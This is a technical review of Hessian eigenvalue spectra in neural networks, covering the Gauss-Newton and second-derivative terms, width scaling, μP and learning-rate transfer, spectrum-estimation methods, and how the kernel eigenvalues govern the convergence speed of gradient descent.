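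Mean-field training is also consistent with the theorem that wide networks are nearly linear within any fixed distance of their initial weights. In the linear example with $n=10{,}000$, the weights travel 0.71 at kernel scaling and about 66 at mean-field scaling. The mean-field distance grows as $\sqrt n$, so it exceeds any fixed distance when $n$ is large enough.

### Maximal-update parameterisation

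The maximal-update parameterisation (μP) chooses the initial weights and learning rates so that the hidden activations change by an amount that does not shrink with width. In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) implement μP for gradient descent by dividing the kernel-scaled output by $\sqrt n$ and multiplying the learning rate by $n$, as in mean-field scaling. μP is useful in practice because the best learning rate for a narrow network also works for a wide one.

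In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Noci and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of $nH$ followed nearly the same curve during training at every width under μP, and the best learning rate did not change with width. Under kernel scaling, the largest eigenvalue rose less during training in wider networks, and the best learning rate changed with width. This difference arises during training, when the kernel changes under μP but stays nearly fixed in a wide kernel-scaled network. The initial spectrum does not explain it, because the outliers of $G$ start at a width-independent size under both scalings.

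For a two-layer linear network with $D$ inputs, they bounded the gap between the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and of the tangent kernel. Let $w$ be the linear map that the network computes and $w_*$ the map that generated the targets. The gap is at most $\|w-w_*\|/\sqrt{nD}$ at kernel scaling and $\|w-w_*\|/\sqrt D$ under μP, where the Hessian is multiplied by $n$. In the single-input example above, the gap under μP is 0.41 and the bound is 1. Three quantities, $w$ and two summaries of the layers' weights, describe the whole training path of this network. Under μP, their update equations do not contain the width. The width affects training only through the initial values of these quantities, which differ from their infinite-width limits by about $1/\sqrt n$.

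They also tracked the largest eigenvalues of $G$ and $S$ separately in this network. Under μP, $G$ drove the early rise of the largest Hessian eigenvalue at all widths. $S$ therefore affects this eigenvalue mainly indirectly, because the second derivatives that make up $S$ also allow the kernel, and hence $G$, to grow.

These observations link learning-rate transfer to curvature but do not prove that transfer occurs. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved it for linear networks with several layers. As the width grows, the best learning rate converges to a positive constant under μP but shifts significantly under the standard and kernel parameterisations.

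*The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez et al., 2024) divides the μP output by a further constant $\gamma$. At initialisation, $G$ is then proportional to $\gamma^{-2}$ and $S$ to $\gamma^{-1}$, so $S/G$ is of order $|r|\gamma$. An output exponent $b$ corresponds to $\gamma=n^{b-1}$, so kernel scaling ($b=1/2$) at width 10,000 is the same as $\gamma=0.01$. Changing $\gamma$ therefore moves the network between the two regimes at fixed width.

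They trained fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks with $\gamma$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$. For small $\gamma$ and squared error, the Hessian hardly changed during training and had ten outliers, one for each class. Its largest eigenvalue scaled as $\gamma^{-2}$. For large $\gamma$, the largest eigenvalue at the end of training scaled as $\gamma^{-2/L}$ in fully connected and convolutional networks, where $L$ is the number of weight matrices. The exact formula for the linear network reproduces both scalings for $L=2$. With $\gamma=n^{b-1}$, the final kernel times $n$ is $2\gamma^{-2}\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}$, which is about $2/\gamma^2$ for small $\gamma$ and $2/\gamma$ for large $\gamma$.

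Large $\gamma$ also removes the outlier at initialisation. At $\gamma=10$, the linear network's largest eigenvalue is only 1.1 times the positive bulk, and the negative bulk is as strong as the positive one. The starting point then resembles a saddle. In experiments at large $\gamma$, training stayed near a saddle for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped.

### Separate measurements since 2025

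*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) measures the size of $S$ relative to $H$ in networks trained on a small dataset of handwritten digits. This ratio fell during training, then levelled off, and it was larger in deeper networks. Changing the width had only small effects, in no consistent direction. This is consistent with the $1/\sqrt n$ law, which concerns operator norms at initialisation. Under kernel scaling, the ratio of Frobenius norms should not depend on width even at initialisation.

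Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, trained a language model with 150 million parameters using CompleteP, an extension of μP to deep networks. They measured the spectra of $G$ and $H$ after 10%, 50% and 100% of training, and the largest eigenvalues of the two matrices agreed each time. They trained at only one width, so the experiment does not test the scaling law.

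The largest eigenvalues agreed even when the model was not nearly linear in its parameters. Meterez and colleagues replaced the network with its first-order expansion at a checkpoint, kept the cross-entropy loss, and continued training. From the 10% checkpoint, the expansion predicted the fall in the loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the training budget. From the 90% checkpoint, it stayed that accurate for the entire test, which covered 10% of the budget.

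The optimiser can also change which term dominates. Adam divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, and the curvature relevant to its steps is the Hessian rescaled in the same way. After this rescaling, the negative eigenvalues of $H$ were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and much larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first weight matrix of the transformer's feed-forward blocks. Meterez and colleagues suspect that neurons that are almost never active cause these negative eigenvalues, because Adam divides their gradients by a number close to zero.

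## What has been measured in practical networks

The theory of wide networks predicts that the Hessian at initialisation has a few large positive eigenvalues and many small ones of both signs around zero. The spectra of trained image classifiers have the same shape. The evidence at initialisation is more mixed, and in one careful measurement negative eigenvalues dominated. Most of the published spectra date from 2016 to 2019 and come from networks far smaller than current models.

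### Estimating a spectrum without storing the matrix

A network with 3.3 million parameters has a Hessian with about $10^{13}$ entries. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, put the storage at about 20 terabytes. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector is much cheaper, because the product is just the rate at which the gradient changes along that vector:

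$$Hv=\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\nabla_\theta\big(\nabla L(\theta)^\top v\big).$$

Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to compute $Hv$ exactly with a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient. The products $Gv$ and $Sv$ can also be computed separately. To get $Gv$, a program computes the change $J_iv$ in the outputs, multiplies it by $A_i$ and propagates the result back through $J_i^\top$. Then $Sv=Hv-Gv$.

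Such products can be used to estimate the trace by choosing $v$ at random. If the entries of $v$ are independent standard Gaussians, $v^\top Hv$ has mean $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ and variance $2\|H\|_F^2$. In the two-layer linear network with $x=1$, $y=1$ and $f=0$, the trace is 2 and the squared Frobenius norm is 6. An estimate from one random vector therefore has a standard deviation of about 3.5, and averaging over about 1,200 vectors reduces this to 0.1.

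The Lanczos algorithm finds individual eigenvalues. It starts from a random unit vector, repeatedly multiplies by $H$, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After $m$ steps, $H$ restricted to these vectors is an $m\times m$ matrix $T$ with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of $T$ quickly approach those of $H$ if those of $H$ are well separated from the rest of its spectrum. Outliers are therefore easy to find, while the negative end of the spectrum is harder. Alain and colleagues needed less computation to find the 20 largest eigenvalues than the three most negative.

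Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, used the same matrix $T$ to estimate the whole spectrum. Let $\ell_j$ be the eigenvalues of $T$, and let $\omega_j$ be the squared first entry of the matching unit eigenvector. For a starting vector $v$ of length 1 and any polynomial $g$ of degree up to $2m-1$,

$$v^\top g(H)\,v=\sum_{j=1}^m\omega_j\,g(\ell_j).$$

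Averaged over random $v$, the left side is the mean of $g$ over all $P$ eigenvalues of $H$. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced $g$ with a narrow Gaussian bump, which a polynomial approximates well, and moved the bump along the eigenvalue axis to trace the density. They checked the method on a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough to calculate the density exactly. With 90 Lanczos steps and ten random vectors, the area between the estimated and exact curves was 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. Ninety steps took about an hour on ten GPUs for the image dataset CIFAR-10, and about 20 hours for an 18-layer network on the much larger ImageNet.

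The bump has a standard deviation of 0.003, so eigenvalues of $-0.001$ and $0.001$ look like a single spike at zero. The method therefore cannot count the weak negative eigenvalues of a very wide network.

### Exact spectra of very small networks

The first studies used tiny networks, so the Hessian's eigenvalues could be computed directly instead of estimated. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST digits and computed every eigenvalue. After training, nearly all of them were close to zero, a few were large and positive, and some small negative ones remained. Adding hidden neurons put more eigenvalues near zero but left the large ones about the same. When they replaced the digits with random patterns, the spectrum at initialisation changed considerably. This change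 is expected if the outliers come from $G$, since the tangent kernel depends on the inputs.

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed the spectrum of a network with 5,000 parameters at a random point and after gradient descent. Negative eigenvalues remained after the loss stopped falling, but they were much smaller in magnitude than the outliers. In another experiment, the inputs came from $k$ Gaussian clusters, one per class, and the network had two hidden layers of 30 neurons. For $k$ equal to 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, the trained network had exactly $k$ eigenvalues above a visible gap. The simple kernel argument for the softmax predicts $k-1$ such eigenvalues, but it applies to a random network with many examples.

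Networks with 30 neurons per layer can show the shape of the spectrum, but they are a poor test of how strongly width suppresses negative curvature, because $1/\sqrt n$ is still 0.18.

### Negative eigenvalues at the start of training

Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the Hessian spectrum of a ResNet-32, a convolutional network with 460,000 parameters, as it trained on CIFAR-10. They report that large negative eigenvalues dominated at initialisation and had disappeared after 400 steps, less than 1% of training. They saw the same on ImageNet and in networks without residual connections.

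This network is too narrow and deep for the width theory to guarantee much, so the result does not contradict it. The standard ResNet-32 has only 16 to 64 channels per layer, so $1/\sqrt n$ lies between 0.25 and 0.125, and the theory's constants can be large with 32 layers. The loss also affects the balance between $G$ and $S$. With ten classes and uniform predictions, every non-zero eigenvalue of $A_i$ is 0.1, while the output gradient $p-y$ has length 0.95. Compared with squared error and residuals of length 1, cross-entropy therefore weakens $G$ tenfold and hardly affects the weight on $S$. Batch normalisation probably weakens $G$ further relative to $S$, since it suppresses the constant component of the kernel that usually produces the largest outlier.

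Other measurements agree on the direction of change. *Neumann Optimizer* (2017), using ten Lanczos steps on batches of 128 examples, found that the most negative eigenvalue decayed towards zero during training while the largest grew almost linearly. Alain and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional ReLU network, and found that the largest positive eigenvalues levelled off on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the behaviour of the most negative eigenvalue depended on the dataset.

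| Source | Network | Negative against positive eigenvalues | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagun, Bottou and LeCun | one hidden layer, MNIST | negative ones small after training | spectrum concentrates at zero |
| Sagun and colleagues | two hidden layers, 5,000 parameters | negative ones much smaller than the outliers after training | some negative ones survive |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | negative ones dominate at the start and are orders of magnitude smaller at the end | large negative ones vanish within 400 steps |
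| Alain and colleagues | LeNet, 3.3 million parameters, MNIST | positive ones much larger | largest positive ones level off |

*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) predicts that the negative eigenvalues are on average proportional to the training loss, and its measurements show that their sum varies linearly with the loss. For cross-entropy, the size of $S$ suggests the same relation late in training, because the loss and the output gradient then shrink in proportion. This does not explain the first 400 training steps of the ResNet-32, because most of the training was still ahead and the residuals were presumably still large.

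The sum of the negative eigenvalues can also stay large when each of them is small. Ghorbani and colleagues found that, at the end of training on ImageNet, the absolute values of the negative eigenvalues summed to 0.434 on their normalised scale, and the positive eigenvalues to 0.449. The squares summed to 0.025 and 0.036 respectively. On CIFAR-10, where the network can fit nearly every example, the squares summed to 0.025 and 0.179. A symmetric bulk adds equally to the negative and positive totals, so near-equal totals on ImageNet are compatible with positive outliers much larger than any negative eigenvalue.

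### Separate spectra for G and S

Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, applied the Lanczos algorithm to $H$, $G$ and $S$ separately, mainly for VGG11, a convolutional classifier with 28 million parameters. To fit the calculation on one GPU, Papyan skipped the step that keeps all the Lanczos vectors perpendicular, which meant storing only three vectors at a time. This produces spurious copies of some eigenvalues, but the estimated densities still matched the exact ones in tests on synthetic matrices.

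In trained networks, the outliers of $H$ appeared at nearly the same positions in the spectrum of $G$ and were absent from the spectrum of $S$. Most of the bulk of $H$ came from $S$. The theory predicts the same division for random networks.

The shape of the bulk differed from the random-matrix model of Pennington and Bahri. For a network trained on MNIST and evaluated on test images, the spectrum of $S$ was almost perfectly symmetric about zero, but its density fell off roughly as $|\lambda|^{-2.7}$, whereas the model's semicircle ends at a sharp edge.

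Papyan's results also contradict an argument for dropping $S$ late in training. Sagun and colleagues had suggested that $S$ is negligible near a minimum if the output gradients are uncorrelated with the model Hessians, because the products then average out. In Papyan's experiments on CIFAR-10, $S$ was never negligible. Relative to $S$, $G$ grew until the training error stopped falling quickly, then shrank until it was negligible. This can happen with cross-entropy because a good fit shrinks both terms, not only $S$.

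The structure behind the outliers changes during training. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) traced the outliers to averages of the output gradients over examples of the same class. Early in training, these averages clustered by output, regardless of the true class. On ImageNet, they began to cluster by true class instead at around epoch 18 for a ResNet-50 and epoch 10 for a VGG16. The early pattern agrees with the theory for random networks, in which each output contributes its own copy of the kernel's spectrum.

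### Steps along negative curvature

Alain and colleagues asked how much an optimiser could gain from directions of negative curvature. They moved the parameters along one Hessian eigenvector $v$ at a time, by $\alpha$ times the component of the gradient along $v$, and compared the true loss with its quadratic approximation. At step 50 of training, the approximation was still acceptable at $|\alpha|=1$ along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, but it failed beyond $|\alpha|=0.05$ along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue.

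If the gradient has no component along a direction with curvature $-\rho$, the quadratic approximation to the loss at distance $s$ along it is $L-\frac12\rho s^2$, which reaches zero at $s=\sqrt{2L/\rho}$. The loss cannot be negative, so it must depart from the approximation at or before that point.

For positive eigenvalues $\lambda$, the best step size was close to $1/\lambda$, which is exact for a quadratic. For negative eigenvalues, it had no clear relation to the eigenvalue and was typically much larger than the $1/|\lambda|$ that other researchers had recommended. The largest possible improvements along single eigenvectors were in directions of negative curvature, but the total over all the computed eigenvectors was larger for positive curvature, because more of them had positive eigenvalues. These totals leave out more than 99.99% of the eigenvectors, since the method returns only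 eigenvalues of large magnitude.

An optimiser that used these directions of negative curvature would also have to keep finding new ones. The curvature along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue stayed high for thousands of steps, but the curvature along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue at step 2,500 was positive at many other steps.

### The Goldilocks zone

The balance between $G$ and $S$ also depends on the scale of the initial weights. In 2019 Fort and Scherlis multiplied standard initial weights by a constant $\alpha$ and measured $\mathrm{Tr}(H)/\|H\|_F$, which they called the excess of positive curvature. This ratio was high only for a limited range of $\alpha$ that includes the standard scale, and they named this region the Goldilocks zone.

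Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024), in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, explained the zone with the split of the Hessian. They considered networks whose outputs grow by $\alpha^L$ when all the weights grow by $\alpha$, where $L$ is the number of layers. A ReLU network without biases has this property. Its first derivatives then grow by $\alpha^{L-1}$ and its second derivatives by $\alpha^{L-2}$. With a softmax temperature $T$, which divides the outputs before the softmax, the Hessian becomes

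$$H_\alpha=\frac{\alpha^{2L-2}}{T^2}\,G(p)+\frac{\alpha^{L-2}}{T}\,S(p).$$

$G(p)$ and $S(p)$ are computed from the derivatives of the original network and the probabilities $p$ of the rescaled one. If $T=\alpha^L$, the probabilities do not change and $H_\alpha=H/\alpha^2$, so the excess of positive curvature is the same at every scale. This contradicts Fort and Scherlis's view that the zone is a region of parameter space.

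At $T=1$, the zone ends at small and large weights for different reasons. Small weights make the predictions nearly uniform, and the ratio of $S$ to $G$ then grows as $\alpha^{-L}$, so halving the weights of a three-layer network raises it about eightfold. Dividing the output by a constant, which moves a network towards mean-field scaling, has the same effect. Large weights push the softmax probabilities towards 0 and 1. Then $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ vanishes, and $G$ with it, but $S$ remains because many of the confident predictions are wrong.

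Vysogorets and colleagues confirmed this in a fully connected network on images of clothing and in LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 61,170 parameters, on CIFAR-10. The excess was high exactly where the operator norm of $G$ exceeded that of $S$. However, they measured both norms in a random subspace of 50 dimensions. In a random subspace of $d$ dimensions, an outlier $\lambda$ of $G$ shrinks to about $\lambda d/P$, while $S$ becomes a random matrix with operator norm of about $2\sqrt d\,\|S\|_F/P$. The comparison therefore depends on the Frobenius norm of $S$, which does not fall with width. For the linear network with $n=10{,}000$, the operator norm of $G$ is 200 times that of $S$ in the full space but only about five times in 50 random dimensions. The excess of positive curvature also fails to reflect how much stronger $G$ is than $S$ in the full space. It is $2/\sqrt6\approx0.82$ for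 that network at both $n=100$ and $n=10{,}000$.

The zone also does not reliably predict whether a network will train. With gradient descent on the full dataset, LeNet-5 never did better than chance for $\alpha$ above 1.8, although the zone extended to 18. All of its outputs became zero for a growing share of the inputs. Many networks that started outside the zone with very small weights trained well, because their weights grew until the networks entered it. At $\alpha=1{,}000$ the fully connected network fitted all its training data, but its test accuracy stopped at 75%, ten percentage points below that of the unscaled network.

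### Training methods that depend on S

$S$ can affect training even where all the large eigenvalues come from $G$. Dauphin and colleagues added a penalty $\rho\|\nabla L\|$ to the loss to favour regions with small gradients. The gradient of the penalty is $\rho H\nabla L/\|\nabla L\|$, so every update contains a Hessian-vector product. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, using either ReLU or GELU, a smooth activation function of similar shape.

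Without the penalty, both versions reached 76.8% on ImageNet. As $\rho$ increased to 0.1, the GELU networks became more accurate and the ReLU networks less accurate. To test whether the activation function's second derivative caused this, Dauphin and colleagues changed only the second derivative that the software returns. A ReLU with a Gaussian bump as its second derivative nearly matched the GELU, and a GELU with a second derivative of zero did about as badly as the ReLU. These changes did not affect how the networks computed their outputs and ordinary gradients, so the difference must come from the part of $S$ that contains $\sigma''$.

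The penalty can fail even with a non-zero second derivative if that derivative is concentrated in too narrow a range of inputs. The function $x\,\Phi(\beta x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, is the GELU at $\beta=1$. As $\beta$ grows, its bend at zero sharpens and it approaches the ReLU. With the penalty, accuracy fell as $\beta$ increased, while ordinary training was unaffected. Dauphin and colleagues suggest that at large $\beta$ only a few neurons contribute to $S$, each with a very large value, so $S$ at a single point gives little information about the surrounding region. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a related method, also works with the ReLU. It compares gradients a small but finite step apart, and that step can cross the points where neurons switch on or off.

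In a second set of experiments, Dauphin and colleagues penalised curvature directly. Adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every parameter raises the average loss by about $\frac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, and the traditional analysis drops $S$ from this trace, leaving $\mathrm{Tr}(G)$. A penalty on $\mathrm{Tr}(G)$ alone improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.6%, but weight noise and a penalty on $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ helped little. They conclude that penalising $S$ is harmful.

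The conclusion is plausible but harder to apply to ReLU networks. Without normalisation layers, a ReLU network has $\mathrm{Tr}(S)=0$, so the two penalties are equal when computed exactly. $S$ then affects the penalty only through noise in the random estimate of $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$. This noise seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, since using two random vectors instead of one did not change the results.

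### Attention and language models

A transformer, the architecture of current language models, alternates attention blocks with feed-forward blocks. The argument about the influence of single neurons applies to the feed-forward blocks, which are ordinary wide hidden layers. It can fail for the attention blocks, which compute a weighted average over other tokens for each token (a word or part of a word).

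Take one attention head and two tokens. The head computes a query vector $q$ and key vectors $k_1$ and $k_2$, each with $d$ entries, and scores the tokens by $q^\top k_t/\sqrt d$. A softmax turns the two scores into weights. With two tokens the weights depend only on the difference $\delta$ of the scores, and the output is

$$f=u_2+\phi(\delta)\,(u_1-u_2),$$

where $\phi$ is the sigmoid and $u_t$ is the output the network would give if token $t$ had all the weight. The parameters that produce queries and keys affect $f$ only through $\delta$. Restricted to them, the model Hessian is

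$$(u_1-u_2)\big(\phi''(\delta)\,\nabla\delta\,\nabla\delta^\top+\phi'(\delta)\,\nabla^2\delta\big).$$

This has the same form as the model Hessian of a network with a narrow layer. The part with $\nabla^2\delta$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, but the other part does not. Under kernel scaling, with independent tokens, $\|\nabla\delta\|^2$ is about 4 at any width. For $u_1-u_2=1$, $\delta=1$ and a residual of 1, $S$ contributes about $-0.36$ to the curvature along $\nabla\delta$ and $G$ only $0.15$, so the loss curves downwards in this direction at any width.

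This curvature weakens as the number of heads grows. If the network adds up $h$ heads with a factor of $1/\sqrt h$, the contribution of $S$ along a direction that changes one head falls as $1/\sqrt h$. A hundred heads reduce it by a factor of 10, whereas 10,000 neurons in a feed-forward layer reduce the corresponding curvature by a factor of 100. Layer normalisation doesn't cause a similar problem, because it divides by an average over all $n$ neurons, and a step of length 1 changes that average only by order $1/\sqrt n$.

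Language models also differ in their number of outputs. They have one for every token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, while their hidden layers may have only a few thousand neurons. The kernel theory treats the gradients of different outputs as perpendicular, because their inner products are of order $1/\sqrt n$. A $K\times K$ matrix of such random entries has an operator norm of order $\sqrt{K/n}$, which is small only if $K$ is much smaller than $n$. The result that every kernel eigenvalue appears $K$ times therefore does not apply directly to these models.

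Meterez and colleagues' language-model measurements fit the simple picture better, although they do not cover initialisation. Strong negative curvature did appear after rescaling for Adam, but almost all of it was in the feed-forward blocks, so attention was not the main source, at least in that network.

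## What the spectrum says about the speed of gradient descent

In a wide network, the positive eigenvalues of the tangent kernel determine the speed of gradient descent. The Hessian has many directions of negative curvature, but it is so weak that the network can fit most of the residual before these directions affect training. Training is slow mainly when the positive eigenvalues are very unequal.

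### One rate for each kernel eigenvalue

For squared error and one output, the gradient of the loss is $J^\top r/M$. A step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ therefore changes the parameters by $-\frac{\eta}{M}J^\top r$. If the network is nearly linear in its parameters, multiplying this change by $J$ gives the change in the outputs, and the residual becomes

$$r_{t+1}=\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{M}\Theta\Big)r_t.$$

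Let $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_M$ be the eigenvalues of $\Theta/M$. If they are all positive, they are exactly the non-zero eigenvalues of $G$. Each eigenvector defines a mode, a pattern of residuals over the training examples. The component $c_j$ of the residual along mode $j$ evolves independently of the others:

$$c_j(t)=(1-\eta\lambda_j)^t\,c_j(0),\qquad L(t)=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_j(1-\eta\lambda_j)^{2t}\,c_j(0)^2.$$

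A component shrinks only if its factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the step size must stay below $2/\lambda_1$. Above this limit, the component along the first mode grows and changes sign at every step. When $\eta\lambda_j$ is small, the component along mode $j$ takes about $1/(\eta\lambda_j)$ steps to shrink by a factor of $e$, which is at least about $\lambda_1/(2\lambda_j)$ steps because of the limit on $\eta$.

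Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that a sufficiently wide network stays within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of its linear expansion throughout training, provided the step size is below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$. They sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it, so their step-size limit uses the eigenvalues of $\Theta$ without dividing them by $M$. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the kernel fell almost as $1/n$, faster than their $1/\sqrt n$ bound.

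For very small steps, the factor becomes $e^{-\lambda_jt}$, where the time $t$ is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Jacot and colleagues use this solution to follow $S$ during training, and it shows that $\mathrm{Tr}(S^2)$ fades with the squared residual. (Their printed exponent lacks the factor $1/M$ that their averaged loss requires.)

### A case with three eigenvalues

Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. With step size $\eta=1$, the first component vanishes in one step. The second needs about 460 steps to fall to 1% of its initial value, and the third about 46,000. Raising the step size to 1.9 roughly halves those two step counts, but at 2.1 the first component grows by 10% per step.

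How fast the loss falls depends on the size of the residual's component along each eigenvector. The table compares a residual with three equal components to one whose squared components are proportional to the eigenvalues.

| Steps at $\eta=1$ | Second component left | Third component left | Loss left, equal components | Loss left, squares proportional to eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% | 66% | 0.98% |
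| 100 | 37% | 99% | 37% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 27% | 0.008% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 37% | 4.5% | 0.001% |

The eigenvalues are the same in both cases. The smallest one determines how long gradient descent takes to remove the whole residual, but it has little effect on the time needed to reach a moderately low loss if little of the residual lies along its mode.

### Why the Hessian's own condition number is misleading

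The condition number of a positive matrix is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, here 10,000. The constant step size with the best worst-case rate is $2/(\lambda_1+\lambda_M)$, which shrinks the slowest component by the factor

$$\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}$$

per step, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. For the three eigenvalues this is 0.9998. At this step size the first component decays just as slowly as the third, because its factor is $-0.9998$.

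The relevant condition number is that of the kernel. $G$ has a large null space, which makes its condition number infinite, but gradient descent on the linearised network never moves along the null directions. In *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, Zhao, Singh and Lucchi leave out the zero eigenvalues of $G$ for the same reason and call the result a pseudo-condition number.

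In the two-layer linear network with $n=10{,}000$, $x=1$, $y=1$ and $f=0$, half of the 20,000 Hessian eigenvalues are negative, and the largest is about 40,000 times the smallest in magnitude. But the kernel is the single number $\lambda=2$, so its condition number is 1. One gradient step with $\eta=0.5$ changes the output by $-\eta\lambda r=1$ and fits the training example exactly.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, extend this argument to networks that are not exactly linear in their parameters. They first show that the argument cannot generally rely on convexity, because the loss is usually not convex in any neighbourhood of a solution. When a network has more parameters than constraints, its solutions usually form a curved surface, which the minimisers of a convex function cannot do.

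Their replacement is a lower bound on the gradient. For the averaged squared loss,

$$\|\nabla L\|^2=\frac{r^\top\Theta r}{M^2}\ge2\lambda_{\min}L,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta/M$. As long as $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive, the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero, so gradient descent cannot stop at a saddle or a poor local minimum. If no eigenvalue of $H$ exceeds $\beta$ along the way and $\eta\le1/\beta$, a step lowers the loss by at least $\frac12\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$, and hence

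$$L_{t+1}\le(1-\eta\lambda_{\min})\,L_t.$$

The condition number in this bound is $\beta/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\beta$ comes from the Hessian and $\lambda_{\min}$ from the kernel. The small and negative eigenvalues of $H$ do not appear in the bound.

### Negative curvature against residual decay

A small displacement along a direction with curvature $-\rho$ grows as $e^{\rho t}$, so escape takes a time of order $1/\rho$. At kernel scaling, $\rho$ is at most of order $|r|/\sqrt n$, so the escape time is at least of order $\sqrt n/|r|$. A mode with a kernel eigenvalue of order 1 decays in a time of order 1 at every width. In the linear network above, the escape time is 100 and the decay time is 0.5.

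The comparison understates the difference, because $S$ shrinks with the residual and takes the negative curvature with it. Consider two training runs that start very close together. Their separation $\delta$ changes at the rate $-H\delta$, so its length grows at a relative rate of at most $\|S\|_{\mathrm{op}}$. Suppose that every model Hessian has an operator norm of at most $c/\sqrt n$ along the way, and let $s_j=|c_j(0)|/\sqrt M$ be the root-mean-square residual in mode $j$. Over the whole of training, the separation then grows by at most the factor

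$$\exp\Big(\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\sum_j\frac{s_j}{\lambda_j}\Big).$$

For the linear network this is a factor of $e^{0.005}$, or growth of 0.5%, and each coordinate of $p$ grows by the same amount in the exact solution. The network fits its example long before it could escape along any direction of negative curvature. Under mean-field scaling, the exponent does not shrink as width increases.

The argument assumes that the residual decays. If the network cannot fit the data, $S$ does not vanish, and even weak negative curvature can eventually affect gradient descent.

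### Kernel eigenvalues smaller than S

The bound is of little use when some kernel eigenvalues are smaller than the operator norm of $S$. For the same three eigenvalues, with equal components, a root-mean-square residual of 1, $c=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the mode with eigenvalue 1 contributes 0.006 to the exponent, but the mode with eigenvalue 0.0001 contributes 58. Reducing the second contribution to 1 would require a width of about 33 million.

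Such small eigenvalues become common as the number of examples grows, because the trace of $G$ does not grow with it. If the trace is 1, at most $\sqrt n$ eigenvalues can reach $1/\sqrt n$. With $n=10{,}000$ and 50,000 training images, at least 49,900 eigenvalues are below 0.01. Cancellation between residuals can also shrink $S$, but not necessarily enough.

The convergence proofs require very wide networks for the same reason. Liu and colleagues require the model Hessian to be small compared with $\lambda_{\min}$ throughout a ball around the initial weights. The ball's radius grows as $1/\lambda_{\min}$, because the weights may have to move far to fit a slow mode, and their bound on the model Hessian grows with the radius. For one hidden layer and a fixed number of examples, the required width grows as $\lambda_{\min}^{-10}$, so halving the smallest eigenvalue raises it about a thousandfold.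 This width is sufficient, but a much smaller one may also be enough.

Even where the linear approximation fails, a mode with a tiny eigenvalue starts out slow because a step along it barely changes the outputs. In wide networks at kernel scaling, slow training therefore comes more from the spread of the positive eigenvalues than from negative curvature. Riedl and colleagues show that a damped second-order step can make the modes converge at more similar rates.

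### How much of the residual lies in the slow modes

The worst case, in which much of the residual lies along the slowest mode, seems to be rare. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, measured the components of the labels and of the residual along each mode for a five-layer convolutional network and a five-layer fully connected one. They used CIFAR-10 and averaged over 500 batches of 100 images. Except at the few largest eigenvalues, the squared label components were roughly proportional to $\lambda_j^2$ and the squared residual components to $\lambda_j$.

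Marreddy and Liu use two similar inputs to explain the pattern for labels. The mode with the smaller eigenvalue is the difference between the two outputs. If similar inputs have similar labels, the labels have only a small component along this mode. For inputs at a small angle $\varphi$, the eigenvalue is of order $\varphi$ and the squared component is at most of order $\varphi^2$. This bound does not establish proportionality, since the component is zero when two neighbouring images have the same label. For the residual, they offer only an informal argument and assume the proportionality in their theorem.

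Under this assumption, they prove that the loss closely follows $\mathrm{Tr}\big[(I-\eta\Theta)^{2t}\Theta\big]$, up to constants, when the loss is a sum over examples. In a convolutional network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this expression tracked the measured loss, while the older bound based on $\lambda_{\min}$ stayed almost flat.

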